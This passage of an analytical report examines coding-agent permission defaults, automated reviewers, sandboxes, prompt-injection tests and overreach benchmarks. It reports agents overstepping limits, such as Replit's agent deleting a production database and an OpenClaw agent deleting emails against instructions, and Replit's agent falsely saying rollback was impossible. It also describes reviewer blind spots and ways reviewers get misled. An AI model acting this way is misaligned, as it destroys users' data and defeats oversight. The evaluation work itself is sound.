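| OpenAI (April 2026), synthetic overreach | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| AmPermBench (April 2026), vague requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Apollo Research (published August 2026), synthetic attacks | 12%, then 7% after changes | Not reported |

Other tests measure outcomes, such as the share of runs that end in harm. Outcomes are closer to what users care about, but they also depend on the model and the program around it, so the effect of the permission default is harder to isolate.

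### Anthropic's tests of auto mode

In March 2026, Anthropic ran the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees' sessions and found a false-block rate of 0.4%. It also tested the reviewer on 52 real cases of overreach, and the reviewer allowed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged.

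The reviewer missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Leaks may be easier to recognize than harmful deletions, since sending a password to an unknown address is suspicious whatever the user asked for, while deleting a branch can be right or wrong depending on the request.

Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false blocks. A fast filter, set to block uncertain calls, missed 6.6% of the overreach and blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. Adding a slower stage that reviews whatever the filter flags cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

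In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't approved a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It also tried changing the reviewer's input. Adding the agent's messages and tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. Removing the user's messages led to the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

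The user's words therefore strongly affect what auto mode allows. *Ajar* (2026) used the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) to make Claude Code propose a set of test actions, and recorded which ones auto mode allowed. When the same instructions were in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every action.

Even a low false-block rate can produce more false blocks than correct ones, because harmless actions are much more common than dangerous ones. Suppose one in 1,000 reviewed actions is dangerous. At the March rates, out of 10,000 actions the reviewer would stop about eight dangerous ones, miss two and block 40 harmless ones. Most false blocks would only require a retry, but they make the number of blocks a poor measure of harm prevented. In its August announcement, Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block,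 and treats this as evidence that auto mode was useful. False blocks alone, at a rate of 0.4%, would produce the same figure if each session had about 26 reviewed actions.

Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permissions, but arguably a step back for people who carefully checked every action. The March figures are out of date because the reviewer then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is older than the current model.

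Apollo's test shows that the reviewer can improve. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a repository was public, and Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

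Across both sets of attacks, misses fell from 12% to 7%. Both figures include the attacks Anthropic had used to make its changes, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence of a general improvement. Anthropic doesn't report whether false blocks rose. It warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses.

### Flagged sessions under manual approval and auto mode

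Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

Harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

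This comparison uses real work, but users chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure, so people working on production databases, where agents could do more damage, may have kept manual approval.

A bigger problem is that Anthropic gives the share of flagged sessions that contained harm, but not how many sessions its system flagged in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would appear in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. Anthropic's data don't show whether flagging rates differed this much. The rates could differ somewhat if a blocked attempt makes a session look suspicious, because auto mode's flagged group would then include more sessions where no harm occurred.

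The grading model can also misjudge what a user wanted. If it makes the same mistakes as the reviewer, it will miss some of the harm the reviewer allowed and make auto mode look safer than it is. The result is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it isn't good evidence that switching to auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

### OpenAI's tests of Auto-review

Trębacz and colleagues reported OpenAI's results for Codex's Auto-review in April 2026. It caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, including unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It also caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when other attacks, such as destructive deletions, were included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not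 serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

In a test for false blocks, Auto-review accepted 99.1% of real sandbox-exit requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. The test counts every approved request as harmless, but people also approve dangerous requests, so some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct blocks.

OpenAI's Auto-review missed 9.7% of overreach cases and Claude Code's reviewer missed 17%, but this doesn't show that Auto-review is better, because the companies used different cases and OpenAI's were synthetic. OpenAI also doesn't say how many cases it used.

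Auto-review can only block actions sent to it. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which denied seven. OpenAI cautions that a model could act harmfully within the sandbox without triggering Auto-review, or disguise a harmful request as a benign one. Attackers can defeat both reviewers and sandboxes, and in testing, OpenAI found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving commands.

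### How much protection comes from the model?

Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in July 2026. The company used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud.

| Product and models | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
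|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average (bypass mode) | 0% (auto mode) |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% (Full Access) | 5.83% (Auto-review) |

In Codex, Auto-review cut successful attacks by 69%, from 137 to 42. In Claude Code, auto mode had almost nothing to prevent, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded in bypass mode. That is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, if all three Claude models faced every attack.

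The choice of model seems to have mattered more than the permission mode. Claude without a reviewer resisted more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol with one. Auto mode's score of 0% therefore mostly reflects Claude's own resistance, or some other protection in Claude Code that stays on in bypass mode. It is weak evidence of how well auto mode would protect a more vulnerable model. The Codex result suggests that a reviewer can help such a model a lot, though about one attack in 17 still succeeded.

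The 720 attempts, none of which succeeded, are also weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would be, because they were 72 scenarios run ten times each. Up to about 4% of new scenarios of the same kind could work, and a sample of 72 might still include none of them.

The attacks were designed to beat Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. This may have made the test harder for the newer Claude models, if they share its weaknesses, or easier, if Anthropic had already trained those weaknesses away. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test left out the protections in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. It also left out Codex's default, in which a person answers the requests.

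The results apply to Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledged that the update could change them.

Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage. But a model's resistance to attackers doesn't help prevent accidents, because they happen while the agent is attempting its user's task.

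### How often agents overreach without approvals

Two benchmarks measure how much AI agents overreach when approvals are turned off, so neither shows how well a product's permission default works.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverEager-Bench, a benchmark of 500 ordinary requests that an agent can complete without overstepping. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains temporary files and the only copy of a production password. An agent that deletes everything tidies the folder but destroys the password.

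The researchers tested four products with the same three models and counted the runs in which the agent overstepped.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands, an open-source agent | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rates of overreach to its tendency to ask before it continues. But they had switched off its confirmations, started Claude Code in bypass mode and removed Codex's sandbox, so the differences must come from something other than these safeguards, such as each program's instructions or tools, or how readily the agent stops to ask in conversation. OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than the others, so it didn't avoid overreach by doing less.

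The rates are probably somewhat too high. When people checked 50 of the runs, they disagreed with the benchmark's label on six of the 25 it had counted as overreach.

Telling the agent what it may do can reduce overreach. In a separate set of 76 paired tasks in Claude Code, removing the paragraph that stated what the agent was allowed to do raised overreach from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. In the main benchmark, where the tasks also varied in other ways, the effect with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

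*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies vague requests to coding agents. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service, each worded in 32 ways. Some wordings name the exact target, while others use a phrase like "the old one" that could fit several.

| Agent and model | Overstepped | Did only what was intended |
|---|---|---|
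| Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 | 27.0% | 21.4% |
| OpenCode with Haiku 4.5 | 27.9% | 19.8% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 32.6% | 15.5% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 46.3% | 36.8% |

In most of the remaining runs, the agent asked a question, refused or stopped without finishing. Among the runs in which it acted, it overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8%. The same model overstepped about equally often in two programs, whereas OverEager-Bench found large differences between programs. The evidence is therefore mixed on how much the program matters without approvals.

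Naming the target made the biggest difference. When an agent acted on a request with an exact target, it did only what was intended 67.9% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest targets. Agents were about as likely to act when a mistake could affect a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). A default that lets the agent decide when an action is serious enough to ask about would therefore have protected these users poorly. But the models were fairly small, and newer ones may be more careful.

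### What auto mode catches when requests are vague

AmPermBench tests auto mode on similar problems. Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs, or restart services. The simulated systems contained both the right targets and very similar wrong ones, such as a colleague's job with nearly the same name. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted 142 unsafe actions, and 115 of them went through.

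| | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the reviewer judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits in the project, which skip the reviewer | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Most of the unsafe edits happened when the agent was supposed to delete stored files. When it couldn't find the usual command, it edited a list of the files in the project folder. The benchmark treated this as deleting the files themselves. In many real projects, such an edit would have no outside effect until someone applied it, and version control could restore the old list. The 81.0% figure may therefore overstate the danger for ordinary coding, though it is more realistic for projects where configuration changes are applied automatically.

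The 70.3% figure is a better measure of the reviewer's own judgement. It is far above Anthropic's 17%, but the two are compatible because Anthropic used overreach from its employees' normal work, while AmPermBench deliberately made right and wrong targets hard to tell apart. The reviewer also doesn't receive the results of the agent's searches, so it often can't check who owns a job or branch.

The reviewer was stricter when a request concerned a production system, but not much better at distinguishing the right target from the wrong one. Across all actions, misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while false blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

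AmPermBench also compares two Claude Code modes using the same model. Claude Code completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely in bypass mode (29.7%) and 42 in auto mode (32.8%). Each task was run only once, so the difference of four could easily be chance. In auto mode, safe completions rose from 14 to 19 out of 32 on tasks that involved restarting services, but stayed the same or fell slightly on the other three kinds of task.

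Safe completion differs from harm prevented because a task still counts as a failure if the reviewer stops a dangerous action and the agent then gives up, even though the user is better off. The results also depend on a model's judgments of which actions were unsafe. A person checked 50 of those judgments and agreed with 44.

### When a command hides what it does

A clear request and a familiar command aren't always enough to judge whether an action is safe. `make clean` normally deletes old build files, but a project can define it to delete the source code too. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem with two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a normal development request can lead to harm. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the tool the user asks the agent to run also destroys a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task is paired with one that has the same request and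 command but a harmless tool.

They compared auto mode with Caper, a reviewer they built. Caper runs the command in a container without network access and records what it changes, which files it reads and where it tries to connect. A model then reads a short report of these effects and decides whether to keep or undo the changes.

| | Tasks ending in harm, SABER | Tasks ending in harm, YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
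|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

The difference between no approval and auto mode can't be attributed to auto mode alone. Both used the same model as the agent, but the runs without approval used a different program around it. Auto mode's reviewer also ran on an OpenAI model instead of Claude.

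The comparison between auto mode and Caper is much better controlled, because both ran inside Claude Code with the same agent and reviewing model. On YoloFS-Ext, 62.7% of tasks ended in harm under auto mode, compared with 6.9% under Caper. A stricter reviewer wouldn't have worked as well. When Wu and colleagues gave their reviewer the full conversation but no report of the commands' effects, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins of dangerous commands because it couldn't tell the two apart.

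The timing of the check also matters. After a command runs, YoloFS shows the agent what changed and leaves it to undo any damage. With YoloFS, 35.3% of tasks on YoloFS-Ext still ended in harm. On SABER, the harm rate was 21.2%, slightly higher than with no approval, partly because an agent can't take back a password it has already sent.

Wu and colleagues built YoloFS-Ext around a weakness that Caper was designed to fix, so Caper's large advantage there won't carry over to every kind of task. Its advantage on SABER was smaller. The researchers also didn't test Caper against attackers who knew about it.

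### How little is known about sandboxes

None of these tests measures what a sandbox prevents, because in none of them did researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with the sandbox on and then off, while keeping the approvals and the reviewer the same.

Trajectory Labs' comparison of Full Access and Auto-review in Codex comes closest to measuring how much harm these safeguards prevent, but Auto-review turns on the sandbox and the reviewer together. The reviewer may account for much of the improvement, because the attacks involved a browser connected through MCP, which Codex's sandbox doesn't cover.

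The other studies provide even less evidence. AmPermBench didn't examine sandboxing, OverEager-Bench switched off Codex's sandbox, and UnderSpecBench ran every agent in a container with restricted network access. Wu and colleagues left out Codex's Auto-review because most of the harms in their benchmarks happen inside the workspace, where it wouldn't be triggered.

SABER's tasks give a rough idea of what a sandbox like Codex's could prevent. A closed network would directly stop the outgoing connections in 66 of the 682 tasks, and probably some of the 104 information leaks. In one of Wu and colleagues' recorded runs, for example, a script that was supposed to check a project's libraries read the passwords in `.env` and tried to send them out, but the connections failed because the container had no network access.

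Blocking network access would do little to prevent harm in the 126 tasks that involve tampering with code or the 82 that involve destroying data, at least when the files are in the workspace. If a project's `make clean` tried to delete both the source code and the `.git` folder, Codex's default would let it delete the source code but not the `.git` folder, so the user could recover only committed work.

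## What do the defaults cost users, and how do users respond?

Approval prompts can interrupt a long coding session more than a hundred times. Users approve nearly all of these prompts, and many avoid them by saving broad allow rules or turning on bypass mode. Sandboxes and automated reviewers greatly reduce interruptions, but there is little good evidence about how much more work users get done as a result.

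### How many prompts users see

In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 Codex actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720, about one in 14, would have stopped the agent until a person answered. With Auto-review, a second agent answered instead, approving 713 and denying seven. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so interruptions fell from 720 to three. The numbers depend on the task and on how a company has set up its sandbox, so other users may see many more prompts.

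Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explained that constantly clicking "approve" slowed people down and could make them less attentive. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, but Anthropic doesn't say how it measured this. The sandbox is off by default, so only users who turn it on see fewer prompts.

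Lists of safe commands seem to help much less. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) applied different permission rules to the records of 52 real coding sessions containing 28,087 tool calls. If every change had needed approval, 53.3% of the calls would have triggered a prompt. An allowlist that permitted edits in the project and familiar commands such as `cargo` and `pytest` would have reduced this to 28.5%, or 8,016 prompts, which is still about 154 per session. One reason is that 39% of the shell commands joined several commands or contained a short script, and a list of command names can't safely approve those.

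Zhao assumes that each prompt takes five seconds, or about 13 minutes per session. Reading carefully takes longer. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16 seconds to judge even a short description. At that speed, the same prompts would take about 41 minutes.

These are estimates, since nobody actually saw the prompts. Zhao also built Aegis OS, a system meant to replace such prompts, and so had an interest in showing that ordinary approval is a burden. In Aegis OS, the agent works on a copy of the project, and a person mainly approves moving the changes back. Zhao estimates that this system would have required only 315 prompts.

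Amazon found that Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls during one week of interactive sessions in its terminal program, according to Giri and Raina. This average appears to include sessions where users had turned prompts off, so users who kept them on probably saw a higher rate.

Amazon's staff also tried Kiro's automated reviewer, "Approve for me", before its release. Over a week, about 30% of actions went to the reviewer, which passed about 2% of those to the user. The reviewer therefore sent users roughly 0.6% of all actions, and users also saw any prompts that their own rules required.

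| Permission set-up | Actions that stop for a person | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Every change needs approval | 53.3% | Zhao's estimate from session records |
| Edits and a list of safe commands run freely | 28.5% | Zhao's estimate from session records |
| Kiro's terminal program before "Approve for me" | 15.8% | Amazon's count over one week |
| Codex's sandbox, with a person approving exits | 7.2% | OpenAI's illustration |
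| Kiro with "Approve for me" | About 0.6%, plus prompts from users' rules | Amazon's internal use over one week |
| Codex's sandbox with Auto-review | 0.03% | OpenAI's illustration |

The rows come from different people doing different work, so they can't show whether Codex's reviewer interrupts less than Kiro's. But the gap between the reviewers and the other set-ups is so large that differences in the work probably don't explain it.

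### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement, and 97.1% of Kiro's. Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many people approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove this. If three in every 100 requests are unwanted, a user who judged every request correctly would approve 97%. A user who refused three at random would also approve 97%, but would stop almost none of the unwanted actions.

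Most requests probably deserve approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls made by its business customers' agents, and Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. OpenAI's Auto-review also approved 99% of the requests it received in the illustration, but that doesn't mean it failed to examine them.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% with users' response to the plans Claude presents before it starts work, 39% of which they reject. This shows that people push back when they have something substantial to judge. But the two rates would probably differ even if people read plans and commands equally carefully. A harmless plan may still not be what the user wants, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for a better one. A command to run the tests gives the user much less to disagree with.

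To measure users' attention, a company would have to compare how often they approve dangerous requests with how often they approve harmless ones. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers approved 86% of the dangerous ones. That result is therefore much stronger evidence of a problem than the 97% figure.

Anthropic had earlier reported a 93% approval rate, both in its March description of auto mode and in its article on containment. The change to 97% means refusals fell from 7% to 3% of prompts, but Anthropic doesn't explain why. People may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer actions that users disliked. Anthropic may also have counted different users or kinds of prompt. The two figures therefore don't show that approval fatigue increased.

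### How users get rid of the prompts

Many users change their settings to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal program had written an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules are broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly as permissive because a script can do whatever a shell command can.

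Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule has removed most of the protection that prompts gave. If they are shares of users with a rule, about half of those users have, which is still roughly a quarter of active users.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. A "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex agent without prompts or a sandbox.

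Users may save a permission rule without considering it carefully. In Claude Code, 62% of users have at some point used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. Choosing "don't ask again" can be sensible for a test command that runs 50 times a day. But the option appears when the user most wants to get back to work, and the rule remains after the task is over.

A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 13.4% of the Kiro sessions in Amazon's sample started with `trust-all-tools`. These are shares of sessions, not users, so a few heavy users could account for many of these sessions. Some users may be following Anthropic's advice to use bypass mode inside a container, but neither company says how many sessions ran in a container.

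These numbers still matter when comparing defaults. If a strict default leads users to run a quarter of sessions without approvals, its overall protection depends partly on what happens in those sessions. A looser default that users leave on could prevent more harm if its reviewer or sandbox works well enough. The approval rate doesn't reflect this effect because it includes only the prompts that users still see.

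### What developers say about their own approvals

Developers who carefully review the code that agents write may still approve agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance.

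The survey asked about seven types of action. Developers were least likely to skip close review when approving access to passwords and other sensitive files (21% often did so) and most likely to skip it when approving use of the internet or connected services (36%). The 61% would include a developer who skips close review only for familiar web requests, which may be reasonable, so it doesn't mean that most careful reviewers approve everything without a close look.

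Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some difference between the groups that the survey didn't measure, such as the kind of work they do, is a more likely explanation than that learning about incidents made people careless. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that warning developers about incidents would be enough to make them read prompts.

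Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, less often approved destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Shell commands usually don't show their effects this way.

Salerno and colleagues followed their 18 interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers:

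- 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skimmed them.
- 20.6% said they approved by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

People's answers also depended on the question. Later in the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, although fewer than half had said they read the requests carefully. Self-reports like these can show that people know about the problem but can't measure how often they approve dangerous requests.

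The interviews help explain why attention falls. One participant tried to check every request and found it exhausting. Another said that clicking "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. A third worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and the participant "stopped caring". Some participants also approved requests more freely when short of time.

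Salerno and colleagues conclude that a product shouldn't treat repeated approval as evidence of what the user wants. This matters for products that learn permissions from past behaviour. If someone has approved 50 web requests without reading them, an allow rule based on those approvals would turn their inattention into a permanent permission.

However, 22.4% of people in the survey said they refused to give blanket permission and preferred to answer each time. The survey also found that 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent administrator rights. Asking only about writing, deleting or gaining privileges would fit what many users say they already do.

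Responding to prompts is also only part of the work of supervising an agent. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The most common difficulty was understanding code they hadn't written. Developers would still have to do that work if every approval prompt were removed, and could have more of it if the agent then produced more code.

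Both surveys recruited volunteers, partly through social media, so their percentages don't describe developers in general. Wu and colleagues discarded most of the responses from their social media and referral channel, mainly because people had finished suspiciously fast.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced Claude Code users auto-approve actions more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. In Anthropic's session analysis, published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until the agent stops.

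Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each action before it runs, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers likewise said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

This reading is plausible, but other explanations could account for part of the pattern. The analysis covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the beginning. Users who approve each action can also stop the agent by refusing a prompt, so they have less need to interrupt it. Interruptions may therefore rise partly because they replace refusals, even if users supervise the agent no more closely.

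People also rarely seem to interrupt because they have spotted a danger. According to Claude's classification of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Wu and colleagues' respondents gave similar answers. Of these, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

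Interrupting an agent works well when it gradually goes off course, for example by rewriting more of a program than the user wanted, but badly when it runs a command that deletes a folder, which can finish before anyone has read it. Anthropic acknowledged in its later article on containment that this kind of supervision requires skill and attention and becomes less practical when people run several agents at once.

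The agent can also stop by itself to ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to have the user choose between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were for approval or confirmation. A default with no approval prompts can therefore still involve the user in important decisions, but only if the model asks when it should.

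### Does auto mode make people more productive?

Anthropic has published two figures suggesting that auto mode increases output and reduces interruptions. In its August announcement, the company says that among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) writes that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

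The first figure is weak evidence because auto mode was optional on those plans at the time, and the people who turned it on may already have been the most active users. In Anthropic's session analysis, experienced users were more likely to let Claude run without approvals, which supports this possibility. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it compared auto mode users with their colleagues or with their own earlier work.

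The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of output. An agent that works without interruption might split its changes into more pull requests, or produce work that takes colleagues longer to check. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents wrote. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the extra pull requests people merged or how long they spent reviewing them.

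The ninefold increase is easier to believe, because auto mode exists to replace prompts. But Vorwerck doesn't explain how Anthropic measured it or what counts as an interruption. People may also give longer tasks to an agent that doesn't need them nearby. A long uninterrupted run is valuable if the agent is doing the right thing, but it wastes more time than a short one if the agent has misunderstood the task.

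Vorwerck describes one customer, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. With manual approval, the agent would probably have stopped at its first prompt after Zhou went to bed. For this kind of work, the benefit comes from letting the agent run unattended rather than from saving a few seconds per click.

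Anthropic chose these customers, so their praise is weak evidence of what typical users think. The limits they set are more informative. Zhou switches back to manual review when Claude reviews a colleague's code. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, checks each action when working on production systems. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three like auto mode but still want to decide for themselves when a mistake would affect others.

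A company could measure how much auto mode helps by randomly assigning users to different modes and comparing their completed work, review time and mistakes. Anthropic doesn't report having done this.

### What automated review costs

An automated reviewer takes time and uses tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Anthropic designed auto mode to limit both. Edits inside the project skip the reviewer, and most other actions need only its fast first check, which produces a single token. The slower second check can reuse nearly all of the text already processed for the first.

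Anthropic says the extra cost is a small number of tokens per tool call but gives no figure. On August 7, it stopped charging for these tokens on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and said it planned to do the same for Enterprise customers and developers using its API. Kiro charges for its reviews, so its users pay to avoid prompts. OpenAI acknowledges that Auto-review is slower than full access but hasn't said by how much.

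Kiro's median review took under a second. The sessions in Zhao's records averaged about 540 tool calls, so sending 30% of those calls to a reviewer at one second each would add less than three minutes. If Kiro instead asked a person about 15.8% of the calls, the roughly 85 prompts would take seven minutes at five seconds each or 23 minutes at 16 seconds each. This comparison is rough because a median doesn't show how long the slowest reviews take, and the estimate leaves out the extra attempt that usually follows a mistaken block.

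The calculation also assumes that the user answers immediately. If a prompt appears just after the user leaves for an hour's lunch, the agent waits for an hour, while a reviewer would normally answer within seconds.

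## What do real incidents show about the defaults?

Agents have done harm despite limits that users thought they had set. In three well-documented cases involving publicly available products, no user approved the specific action that went wrong. Two of the users had given written instructions that the agent didn't follow, and the third had given an approval that covered more than he realized. These cases can't show which default is safest, because nobody knows how many similar sessions went well and it's often unclear which settings were in force.

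### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a software development platform. The agent deleted the app's production database, which held contact details for executives. Lemkin had announced a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the software should change. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025).

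It isn't clear which permission setting was active, and no approval prompt seems to have appeared. Wang and colleagues placed early versions of Replit Agent among the products that start with few limits, so Lemkin's instructions may have been the database's only protection.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back. He recovered it manually, Fortune (2025) reported. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

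Claude Code's default at the time required approval for most commands, so it would probably have stopped the agent and shown Lemkin a prompt. People often approve dangerous commands, but Lemkin expected no changes, so any request to make one should have looked wrong to him. Claude Code's current reviewer could also block the deletion, both because Lemkin had forbidden changes and because it normally blocks the deletion of a database that the user didn't name. A sandbox might have helped less. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* explains that Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit and used its database. A boundary around the whole project would therefore have enclosed both the agent and the data.

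Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode. He also offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation, according to NDTV.

Separating the databases is the most dependable of these changes because it protects the real data even when the agent misunderstands an instruction and the user isn't watching. Planning-only mode lets users do with a setting what Lemkin had tried to do with a written request, and neither change depends on users reading more prompts.

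### An OpenClaw agent and a crowded inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue used her phone to order it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer.

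The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue believes that the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which the program shortens the conversation so that the model can still read it. Compaction could plausibly have removed her instruction, but this explanation is Yue's own inference. If she is right, testing on the small inbox would not have revealed the problem, because the conversation never became long enough to trigger compaction.

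OpenClaw's current default, which runs commands without asking, can't have caused the incident because OpenClaw introduced it afterward, in April. Yue's settings are unclear, and an approval rule for shell commands might not have covered the tool that deleted the emails.

Some other products have defaults that might have helped. Anthropic prohibits Claude's browser extension from permanently deleting emails, but the rule works only if Claude follows it. ChatGPT may ask before it deletes something through a connected app. An automated reviewer that reads the user's messages could have blocked the deletions, unless compaction had also removed the instruction from the reviewer's copy.

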